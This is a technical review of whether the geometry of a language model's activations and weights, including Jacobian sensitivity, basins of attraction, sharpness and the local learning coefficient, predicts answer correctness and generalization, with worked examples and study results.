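# Activation-space geometry as a signal of how reliable a model's beliefs are

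## What does it mean to judge a belief by the geometry of a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To compute these probabilities, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token in the text. These lists are called activations, or hidden states. A list of 2,560 numbers is also a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, so researchers can measure how close it is to other points, how much the output changes if it moves slightly, and how far it can move before the answer changes. They hope that the space around an activation looks different when the answer is right than when it is wrong. A developer could then flag a bad answer without knowing the correct one.

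### One question, layer by layer

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it, a small, open 34-layer model from Google. The model has one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them rather than replacing them.

They used a lens, which converts an intermediate activation into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, to see what the total holds partway up. At the Dallas token, *Texas* is readable from layer 6, although the top word there is still *Dallas*. At the last token, where the model must give its answer, *Texas* appears at layer 23 and *Austin* at layer 26. *Austin* gets 92% of the probability at the final layer.

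A pattern can be readable in a model's activations and still have no effect on its answer, though. Replacing the *Texas* component of the Dallas activation with *California* at layer 21 changed the answer to *Sacramento*, at 89%. Over 40 pairs of U.S. cities, this swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same swap at the last token, where *Texas* is just as readable, did so for at most 8% of pairs.

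The model gets 25 of 46 such U.S. questions right. In most of its errors, it stops halfway. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, it answers *Florida* instead of *Tallahassee*. The same question format therefore produces both right and wrong answers, which a reliability measure has to tell apart.

In the last step, the model multiplies the final activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get one score per token (a logit), and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities $o_i$ that sum to 1. Output entropy, $-\sum_i o_i \log_2 o_i$, measures how spread out these probabilities are, so low entropy means high confidence. If *Austin* has 92% and one other token has 8%, the entropy is 0.40 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split between two tokens. A variant, semantic entropy, is computed by sampling several whole answers, grouping those with the same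 meaning and measuring the spread over the groups, so "Austin" and "Austin, Texas" do not count as a disagreement.

### How far a nudge travels

The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of a function's partial derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes. If the activation changes by a small amount $\Delta h$, the probabilities change by about $J\,\Delta h$. The Jacobian norm summarizes this local sensitivity as a single number. It can be the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any change in the activation.

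Studies differ in which part of the network their Jacobians cover. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes the Jacobian of one layer at a time. Since a layer adds an update to its input, its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of that update. For a model with Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, this matrix has about 6.5 million entries. The lens that finds *Texas* early in the Dallas example uses the Jacobian from a given layer to the final layer, averaged over many prompts.

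Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, take only the final step, from the last hidden state to the probabilities. They define a safety margin, $\epsilon / \lVert J \rVert_F$: to a first approximation, any nudge shorter than this changes the probabilities by at most $\epsilon$. They argue that a high probability does not guarantee a robust internal state. That is fair, but their own formula also shows how closely the two are tied. They prove that

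$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i o_i^2\, \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the output vector for token $i$ (its row of $W$) and $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of these vectors. With only two candidate tokens a distance $D$ apart, one of them at probability $p$, the norm works out to $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)D$. That is 0.35$D$ at an even split, 0.10$D$ at 92% and 0.014$D$ at 99%. The norm collapses as confidence rises, and it does so whether the favored token is true or false. So a Jacobian norm that passes through the softmax contains a good deal of plain confidence, and a finding that correct answers have low sensitivity means little until someone has controlled for that.

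The Jacobian describes the effect of only very small changes to the activations. For larger changes, researchers use the idea of a basin of attraction, the set of states from which a dynamical system ends up in the same state or region. If the state is a marble in a bowl, the basin's width is how far one can push the marble before it rolls into the next bowl. In a language model, the layers play the role of time.

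*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gives some direct support for this picture. It reports an experiment that gradually changed the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changed within a region but changed sharply at a boundary. Untrained networks showed no such regions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) offer a way to measure a basin's width. They rotate an early activation toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and record the angle at which the effect near the end of the network crosses a threshold. This angle is smaller for a meaningful direction, such as one for gender or wealth, than for a mixture of two such directions. The width therefore depends on the direction. A flat response alone doesn't establish a basin, since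 later layers must also pull a displaced activation back.

### Inputs, activations and weights

Papers in this area move between three spaces, sometimes within a paragraph. In input space, researchers change the text or its token vectors and observe the output. In activation space, they keep the text fixed and change a hidden state mid-computation, as in the Texas swap. The network stays fixed in both cases, and sensitivity and basins belong here.

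Flat and sharp minima are points in weight space, where each point is a complete setting of a network's parameters. Training searches this space for a low loss (a low total error on the training data). The loss rises slowly around a flat minimum and steeply around a sharp one. This curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of its eigenvalues. Flatness is ordinarily a property of a model and its training data, not of the model's answer to a particular question.

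The spaces do have a mathematical connection. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, build on an argument by Ma and Ying that starts from the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. A nudge to $x$ changes the product $W_1x$, and so does a nudge to $W_1$. Everything downstream sees only the product, so it reacts to both in the same way. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared error, it follows that

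$$\text{average squared input sensitivity} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert W_1\rVert^2}{\min_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}\times \text{sharpness},$$

with the trace of the Hessian as the sharpness.

This is an upper bound, so a flat minimum limits sensitivity, but low sensitivity does not imply a flat minimum. The fraction in front can vary enough between networks to hide the relationship. Sharpness also depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights a network uses. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero), doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can change the sharpness without changing any output. Chen and colleagues add that Hessian-based flatness becomes unreliable under cross-entropy, the standard training loss for language models. Applying a result about flat minima to activations therefore requires further work.

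### What counts as a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) starts from the idea that a belief is correct when it is true, and examines whether any internal state of a model represents the world or whether the model merely predicts text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) discusses four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. According to the paper, neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own.

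Researchers can measure beliefs without settling this question. For their experiments, they can define a belief as an answer the model tends to give, together with the internal state that produces it, without implying anything about whether the model is conscious.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example of such a state in *The Shape of Beliefs*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). This model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so plotting its next-token probabilities directly shows its estimate of the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the estimate closely matches the true curve.

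They then varied the curve's mean and spread. When they held the spread at 100 and moved the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth bent line. Varying the spread around a fixed mean gave a second line, roughly perpendicular to the first. Both lines lie on a curved surface, where an activation's position corresponds to the model's current estimate. Because of this curvature, when Sarfati and colleagues pushed activations in a straight line from the "300" region toward the "700" region, the output at the halfway point had a mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. When they followed the bent line instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

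They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property from a model's activations. The probes picked the right mean out of nine options with an accuracy of 0.87 at the lowest layer and 0.99 at the highest.

In another experiment, the source switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's mean shifted quickly, while its spread widened and then took about 300 tokens to settle back. An ideal Bayesian observer who assumes a single unchanging source would adapt much more slowly, with an estimated mean of only about 336 after 100 of the new numbers. The model doesn't behave like that observer, which is hardly a defect here because the source did change. The model also outputs a bell curve after only 100 numbers, which are too few to show that shape. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of a prior bias toward normal distributions.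 The neat geometry reflects what the model has inferred, partly from that bias, and it would be neat whether or not the inference was correct. The study also covers only numerical inputs, so beliefs about state capitals, for example, may not lie on surfaces this tidy.

### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

Those probes identify which estimate the model holds. To judge reliability, a score has to track whether the answer is correct, which is usually measured by AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the score never ranks a pair in the wrong order. A high AUROC alone does not show that looking inside the model improves on using its output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model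 Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested this by adding hidden states to the combined output signals, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on one type of task and 0.039 on the other.

Crossing stability with correctness gives four kinds of answer. The entries below are invented examples.

| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stable** | *Austin*, however one rewords the question or nudges the activation | *Houston*, just as firmly |
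| **Unstable** | *Austin*, but a slight rewording gives *Dallas* | *Houston* this time, *Dallas* the next |

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) drew a similar grid for errors only, sorting them by the model's certainty and by whether it can produce the correct answer in other circumstances. Certainty and stability are closely related, but a model can be certain of an answer that changes with the prompt. In an example from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, and it answered hydrogen gas with probability 0.98 and a semantic entropy of practically zero. The prompt included a preamble in which a child asked for help with a school project. Without the preamble, the model consistently gave the right answer, hydrogen chloride. The error was stable under resampling but not under a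 change of prompt, so a claim of stability is incomplete without the kind of disturbance it covers. The same study found many correct answers with low certainty, so some cases also fall in the "unstable and right" box.

Three of the four combinations of stability and correctness are comparatively easy for a stability score. Stable right answers score high and unstable wrong answers score low, as they should, while unstable right answers cause some false alarms. But stable wrong answers, or entrenched errors, get the same high score as knowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that semantic entropy is about as good as chance at detecting errors that a model repeats in every sample.

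An overall AUROC can hide a score's failure to detect entrenched errors. Suppose a score ranks correct answers above unstable errors 90% of the time but above entrenched errors only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If a fifth of the errors are entrenched, the overall AUROC is still 0.82. If three fifths are, it falls to 0.66, even though the method is the same.

Some errors also can't be detected from activations, however good the measurement. In the number experiment, just before the switch, the model has seen 1,000 numbers centered on 300, and its activation is the same whether the next number comes from the old source or the new one. Its estimate is right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, so no function of that activation can tell the two apart. The same might be largely true of a falsehood that the training text repeated as consistently as a truth. Other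 errors could leave a trace, for example if the model stopped halfway, as with Tampa, or if a preamble displaced an answer that the model otherwise gives. A stability measure can detect an entrenched error only by picking up such a trace, which is something other than stability. Comparing right and wrong answers that are equally stable and equally confident would show whether the geometry still separates them.

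## Do low sensitivity and flat minima predict that a network generalizes?

A network generalizes if it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. Researchers call the difference between the two error rates the generalization gap. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are random, so you can't infer much about the gap from a perfect training score. It would be useful to find a property of the trained network that predicts the gap. Two of the main candidates are low sensitivity to the input and the flatness of the minimum where training ended, which researchers have considered since the 1990s.

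### Where the idea came from

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the case for flat minima most fully in a 1997 paper. They argued that a network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to write down, because its weights can be rounded coarsely without raising the loss much. A network with a short description has less room to store chance details of its training data. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues describe a more geometric intuition in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). The loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data, as if it had shifted a little. After the shift, a network at the bottom of a wide valley still has a low loss, while one in a narrow valley may have a higher loss.

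Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. Larger batches make better use of parallel hardware, but networks trained with them did worse on test data. In 2017, Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that these networks also converged to sharper minima. The finding revived interest in flatness, but it didn't show whether flatness affects generalization, because batch size could have changed sharpness and test error separately.

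### Sensitivity to the input

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied sensitivity to changes in the input instead of the weights. They trained fully connected image classifiers, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The largest experiment covered 335,671 networks with randomly chosen widths, depths, optimizers, learning rates and other settings. The networks had up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. For the main comparison they kept only networks that had fit their training data, which left 2,160 with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. Because these networks made almost no errors on their training data, their generalization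 gap is practically the same as their test error.

Their main measure was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $J$ of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels, averaged over the test images. Computing it requires no labels. If one adds random noise of variance $\epsilon$ to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about $\epsilon \lVert J \rVert_F^2$. A ReLU network also divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. Their second measure was the number of "transitions", or crossings from one region to another, as the image slides sideways.

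One experiment compared a network's sensitivity near its training data with its sensitivity elsewhere. It measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses through input space, using a 20-layer network trained on MNIST 128 times. Some ellipses passed through three training images, and others were random and stayed far from any real digit. The norm fell sharply close to the training images but stayed uniform along the random ellipses. Between the training images, it was lower when all three showed the same digit than when they showed different ones. Mixtures of three 7s still look somewhat like a digit, but mixtures of a 3, a 5 and a 7 generally don't. The low sensitivity is therefore local, and measurements at random points would have missed it.

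Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Training with true rather than random labels reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the images, using ReLU units instead of a type that saturates, and training on small batches instead of the full dataset each had the same effect. Across networks of all shapes, a lower norm also went with a smaller gap on every dataset they examined. Transitions didn't predict the effect of full-batch training, and they couldn't be used to rank networks of different sizes, because a network with more units has more boundaries to cross.

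This is good evidence that the Jacobian norm predicts generalization, though part of the correlation may come from confidence. As in a language model, a norm taken after the softmax shrinks as confidence rises, and a network that is often unsure on test images probably makes more mistakes. The Jacobian of the raw scores, before the softmax, predicted test performance less well, which fits this explanation. Novak and colleagues warn against extending the result to every task. A good image classifier should be insensitive to small changes in a photograph, because they rarely change what it shows, but in weather forecasting a small change in the input can matter a great deal.

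### One function, two sharpnesses

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised an objection to measuring flatness by the Hessian. A very small network is enough to show it. Let the network multiply its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and train it on one example, with input 1 and target 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, and any two weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly. At these points the Hessian is

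$$H=\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The zero belongs to the direction along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, where the loss stays at its minimum.

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well. Yet the largest eigenvalue is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ raises the loss to 0.005 at the first and to 0.5 at the second. The eigenvalue is above 10,000 at (100, 0.01), and it has no upper limit among settings that give these same outputs.

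ReLU networks allow the same rescaling, so part of the loss surface's shape reflects how the weights express the function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points this out for networks with one hidden layer. A sharp minimum therefore doesn't by itself cause poor generalization, but the two could still be correlated among networks that ordinary training produces, since training may rarely end at settings as lopsided as (100, 0.01).

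The objection doesn't apply to the input Jacobian, which depends only on the function the network computes. In the small example, it equals $w_1w_2=1$ at both settings. But the Jacobian with respect to a hidden activation can change even when the function doesn't. In the example, the hidden activation is $w_1x$, and the derivative of the output with respect to it is $w_2$, which is 1 at the first setting and 0.1 at the second. Comparing activation sensitivity between two models is therefore risky unless one accounts for the size of the activations. Comparing two answers at the same layer of one model is safer, since both use the same weights.

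Supporters of flatness replied with measures that rescaling can't change. Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small perturbations, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it involves. In the example, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1^2w_2^2 & w_1w_2\\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2w_2^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

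at every minimum with positive weights, and its largest eigenvalue is always 2. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reaches the same goal by another route. It measures the length of a step in weight space by how much the step changes the network's output probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix. The proof of invariance requires the gradient of the loss to be zero, so it holds at an exact minimum.

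Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's final scores. Once the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying those scores by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident and lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness, without changing any of its decisions. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also ran their tests with scores rescaled to a standard spread.

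### Tests on thousands of networks

An invariant measure can still fail to predict generalization, so researchers have to test it by experiment. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, which covered more than 40 measures. They chose seven training settings with three values each and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination ($3^7 = 2{,}187$). With repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, so that no measure could succeed just by detecting which networks had fit the data more closely.

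They scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares networks in pairs. It is 1 if the measure always ranks the network with the larger generalization gap higher, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it always gets the order wrong. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly. Their sharpness measure divides the size of the weights by the largest perturbation size at which even the worst-case perturbation keeps the training error below 10%. A second version scales the perturbation to the magnitude of each weight.

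| Setting that varied | Plain sharpness | Magnitude-aware sharpness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.824 |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.185 | 0.269 |
| All networks together | 0.400 | 0.484 |

These results are strong by the standards of the field. A measure from a well-known theoretical bound, based on each layer's largest stretching factor, scored −0.537. The entropy of the network's outputs scored 0.148, so here a geometric measure did better than a simple measure of confidence. The comparison is a little unfair to confidence, because stopping all the networks at the same training loss had removed most of the differences in confidence between them.

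The dropout row shows that an overall score can hide a failure on one setting. Dropout switches off random units during training and usually reduces the gap. When only the dropout rate varied, plain sharpness ranked the networks the wrong way round more often than not. An overall score can also reward a measure that tracks just one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that detected only a network's depth, and guessed otherwise, would still reach a $\tau$ of 0.362 across all networks. They therefore also averaged the scores from varying one setting at a time. On this average, the depth-only measure falls to 0.11, while magnitude-aware sharpness gets 0.516.

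Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to averaging altogether in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argued that a theory of generalization should hold under every experimental change it claims to cover, so it should be judged by its worst case. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, varying the width, depth, learning rate and amount of training data. For each measure, there was some change to the training setup for which its prediction of whether generalization would improve or worsen was always wrong.

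That standard is very strict, and the measures did better on narrower tasks. Most of them reliably predicted the effect of more training data. Measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. Some measures of tolerance to random noise in the weights predicted the effect of width and depth in a large share of cases. Sharpness might still be useful for comparing networks from a single, familiar training setup, but a good record in one setup doesn't carry over to another.

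### Larger models

Jiang and Dziugaite used small image classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested transformers, the architecture behind language models. They measured adaptive sharpness, so rescaling can't explain their results. They compared only models with the same architecture, which should have made generalization easier to predict.

They first studied 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. They then studied 72 versions of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. On three altered test sets, including one of sketches, the sharper versions consistently made fewer errors. Finally, they studied 50 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, fine-tuned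 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. On one set of trick questions, their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%, but the correlation $\tau$ never exceeded 0.04.

To test whether the earlier results were due to transformers or to large datasets, they trained 200 convolutional networks (ResNets) and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Sharpness did correlate well with test error among ResNets that shared the same data augmentation. Across all the ResNets, $\tau$ was 0.30 for one variant of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, $\tau$ fell to −0.68 for one variant.

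The learning rate offers a partial explanation. In these experiments, a higher learning rate tended to go with lower sharpness. A high learning rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch, so flatter networks tend to have lower error. But when fine-tuning CLIP, it damages features that the model learned from a much larger dataset, and flatter networks tend to have higher error. Sharpness would then mostly reflect the training procedure, and its correlation with error would change sign whenever the procedure's effect on error did.

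Andriushchenko and colleagues also analyzed a model simple enough to solve exactly. It predicts with a weight vector $\beta$, each entry of which is the product of two trained numbers, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. With suitable scaling, the average adaptive sharpness at a minimum equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, and the worst-case version equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. A small sum favors solutions with few nonzero entries, which is right if only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum favors spreading the weight evenly, which is right if many inputs matter about equally. The better version therefore depends on the data, and even when they used that version, $\tau$ was only around 0.8.

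Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, had reached a related conclusion using the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. This matrix has a few directions in which the outputs respond strongly to training and many in which they respond weakly. Correct labels lie mostly along the strong directions, which a network learns quickly. Random label errors lie largely along the weak directions, which the network learns slowly, and learning them leads to overfitting. In this theory, close alignment between the labels and the strong directions predicts good generalization, and the size of the Jacobian alone does not measure that alignment.

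Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method designed to find flat minima, often improves test accuracy, but this doesn't establish that flatness is the cause. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that flatness implies generalization for some two-layer ReLU networks. They also found that, for other such networks, some of the flattest possible solutions fail to generalize.

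### Correcting for more symmetries

Adaptive sharpness may have failed on transformers because it corrects for too few of the weight changes that leave a network's output the same. Attention uses the product of two weight matrices, $W_QW_K^\top$, to determine how much to draw on each earlier token. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QA$ and $W_K$ with $W_KA^{-\top}$ leaves this product unchanged. This gives a much larger family of equivalent settings than rescaling individual weights does. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) treats all settings in such a family as a single point, then measures how steeply the loss can rise along the shortest paths, or geodesics, in the resulting curved space.

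Their geodesic sharpness correlates much more clearly with the generalization gap. On the 72 CLIP models, $\tau$ went from −0.41 with adaptive sharpness to −0.71. On 35 of the BERT models, it went from 0.06 to 0.28 or 0.38, depending on the choice of metric. The symmetries had therefore been obscuring the correlation. But the correlations have opposite signs. Sharper CLIP models tended to generalize better, whereas among the BERT models the flatter ones did. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure as a predictor until someone can explain the change of sign. A user who doesn't know the sign in advance needs labeled test data to find it, and could use the same data to measure the gap directly.

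Other recent work is similarly mixed. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) summarizes the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues with a form of entropy and reports a strong correlation with the gap. But its tests use ResNets and a small vision transformer on small image datasets, where earlier measures had also done comparatively well. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, because slightly changing the learning rate or switching to another variant of stochastic gradient descent can reverse a measure's trend as the training set grows, even when the change barely affects the network. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) covers more than 10,000 models and adds test data that differ systematically from the training data. These differences and the choice of architecture substantially changed how well many of the measures predicted the gap.

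### Volume instead of curvature

The local learning coefficient, a different measure of flatness, comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues, including nearly all neural networks. Near a minimum, the weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value occupy a volume that shrinks as $\epsilon$ does, roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

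For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the set is the interval where $|w|\le\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. For the loss $w^4$, it is the interval where $|w|\le\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller narrows the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only 10. The Hessian at the minimum is zero for both $w^4$ and $w^6$, but their coefficients differ, at 1/4 and 1/6. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the coefficient. For the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, it is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because at each point the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays at its minimum in the other.

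In a model with $d$ weights and no flat directions, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ is a kind of effective number of parameters. Watanabe also proved that, under certain conditions, the expected excess loss on new data after $n$ training examples is about $\lambda/n$, which is 0.01 for $\lambda=1{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$. The theorem applies to Bayesian prediction, which averages over many weight settings in proportion to how well they explain the data. Ordinary training produces only one setting, so the result doesn't automatically apply to it.

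No one can compute these volumes directly for a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised an estimate that starts from the trained weights $w^*$ and takes noisy steps that stay close to them:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average loss during the noisy steps}-\text{loss at }w^*\right).$$

If the loss rises little, the region is broad and $\hat\lambda$ is small. The estimate depends on practical choices such as step size. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the expected loss over all new data.

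### From a network's average to one answer

Sharpness and the local learning coefficient are each a single number for a whole network, so they can't be used to rank its answers by reliability. Using curvature to assess a single answer requires measuring the curvature of the loss on that answer alone.

The input Jacobian is easier to apply, since Novak and colleagues computed it at each image before averaging. They plotted its norm against the loss on individual test images, using random subsets of 1,000 images and five networks per dataset. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones.

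The cause is again the softmax. If the raw scores of all classes are about equally sensitive to the pixels, the sensitivity of the correct class's probability $p$ is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is the same when $p$ is 1% as when it is 99%.

The norm of the full Jacobian also depends on how the incorrect classes share the remaining probability. Suppose the correct class in a ten-class problem gets 1%. If the other nine classes share the remaining 99% equally, Novak and colleagues' approximation gives a norm about 27 times as large as when the correct class gets 99% and the others share the remaining 1%. The larger norm reflects the network's uncertainty about which class is correct. If a single wrong class gets the whole 99%, the norm is as small as when the correct class gets 99% and that wrong class gets 1%.

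A measure can therefore rank networks well and still miss their most confident errors. Suppose two networks have a norm of 0.25 on every answer they are unsure about and 0.01 on every other answer. In both networks, half of the unsure answers are wrong, and another 5% of all answers are confidently wrong. Network A is unsure about 5% of its answers, so its error rate is 7.5% and its average norm is 0.022. Network B is unsure about 20% of its answers, so its error rate is 15% and its average norm is 0.058. The average norm is correctly lower for A, the better network. But within each network, the norm separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.65 for A and 0.77 for B. The AUROC is lower for A because two thirds of its errors are confident, compared with one third of B's.

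## Are language models less sensitive around answers they get right?

Researchers have measured a language model's sensitivity at its output layer, inside its attention, and across the whole network. Some of these measures separate right answers from wrong ones, and a few improve on the model's own confidence, though most of the improvements are small. The output-layer measure can't add any information to the output probabilities.

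### At the output layer

Liu and colleagues call their safety margin from *Beyond Confidence*, $\epsilon/\lVert J \rVert_F$, the Token Constraint Bound. Their formula for the norm follows from the chain rule. The scores are $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the last hidden state, and the derivative of $o_i$ with respect to $z_j$ is $o_i(1-o_i)$ if $i=j$ and $-o_io_j$ otherwise. Multiplying by $W$ gives a matrix whose row $i$ is $o_i(w_i-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is again the probability-weighted average of the output vectors, or embeddings, $w_i$. Adding up the squared lengths of the rows gives

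$$\lVert J \rVert_F^2=\sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2.$$

With only two candidate tokens, the norm shrinks as confidence rises, regardless of which token is correct. If *yes* and *no* have one-dimensional embeddings of +1 and −1, the norm is $2.83\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of *yes*. It falls from 0.71 at $p=0.5$ to 0.028 at $p=0.99$, so with $\epsilon=1$ the bound rises from 1.4 to 36.

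A very unsure model can look as stable as a confident one. Suppose $V$ tokens are equally likely and their embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The squared distance from each embedding to the mean is then $1-1/V$, and the norm is $\sqrt{V-1}/V$, or about $1/\sqrt V$. For 2,500 tokens that is 0.02, the same as for two orthonormal tokens with one at 99%. When thousands of tokens share the probability, each has so little that a nudge can't change it by much. But the tokens are tied, so the smallest nudge can change which one is most likely. A large bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would keep its first choice, although Liu and colleagues present it as a measure of that.

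In a trained model, $W$ is the same for every question, and $\mu$ depends only on $W$ and the probabilities. Two hidden states that produce the same probabilities must therefore give the same norm. Unlike entropy, the norm also depends on the token embeddings, so a split between two tokens with similar embeddings counts as less sensitive than the same split between two tokens with distant ones. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by moving the embeddings of ten competing tokens while holding the probabilities fixed, and the bound changed in the predicted direction for 90% of prompts. In ordinary use, though, the embeddings don't change between questions, and the norm remains a function of the output probabilities.

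Correlations for Llama-3.1-8B also show that a model can look stable either when it is unsure or when it is confident, so a large bound alone doesn't distinguish the two. Over 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i o_i^2$, which is 1 when the model is certain and $V$ when $V$ tokens are equally likely. The model therefore looked most stable where it was least sure. The bound's correlation with the logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores, was −0.40. After the prompts were modified to make the model predict confidently, the correlations over the resulting 360 prompts were 0.08 with effective vocabulary size and 0.62 with the logit margin.

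Liu and colleagues don't report how well the bound separates right answers from wrong ones, but some of their averages, which they describe as illustrative, are discouraging. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the bound averaged 772 for a group of questions that the model got 90% right and 1,983 for an "ambiguous" group that it got 40% right, even though they count a low bound as one sign of ambiguity. They also tried eight prompts on a single problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The only prompt that led to the right answer had a bound of 8.2, and the other seven had bounds from 10.4 to 49,450. The model's confidence would have been equally misleading, because the successful prompt also had the largest effective vocabulary size.

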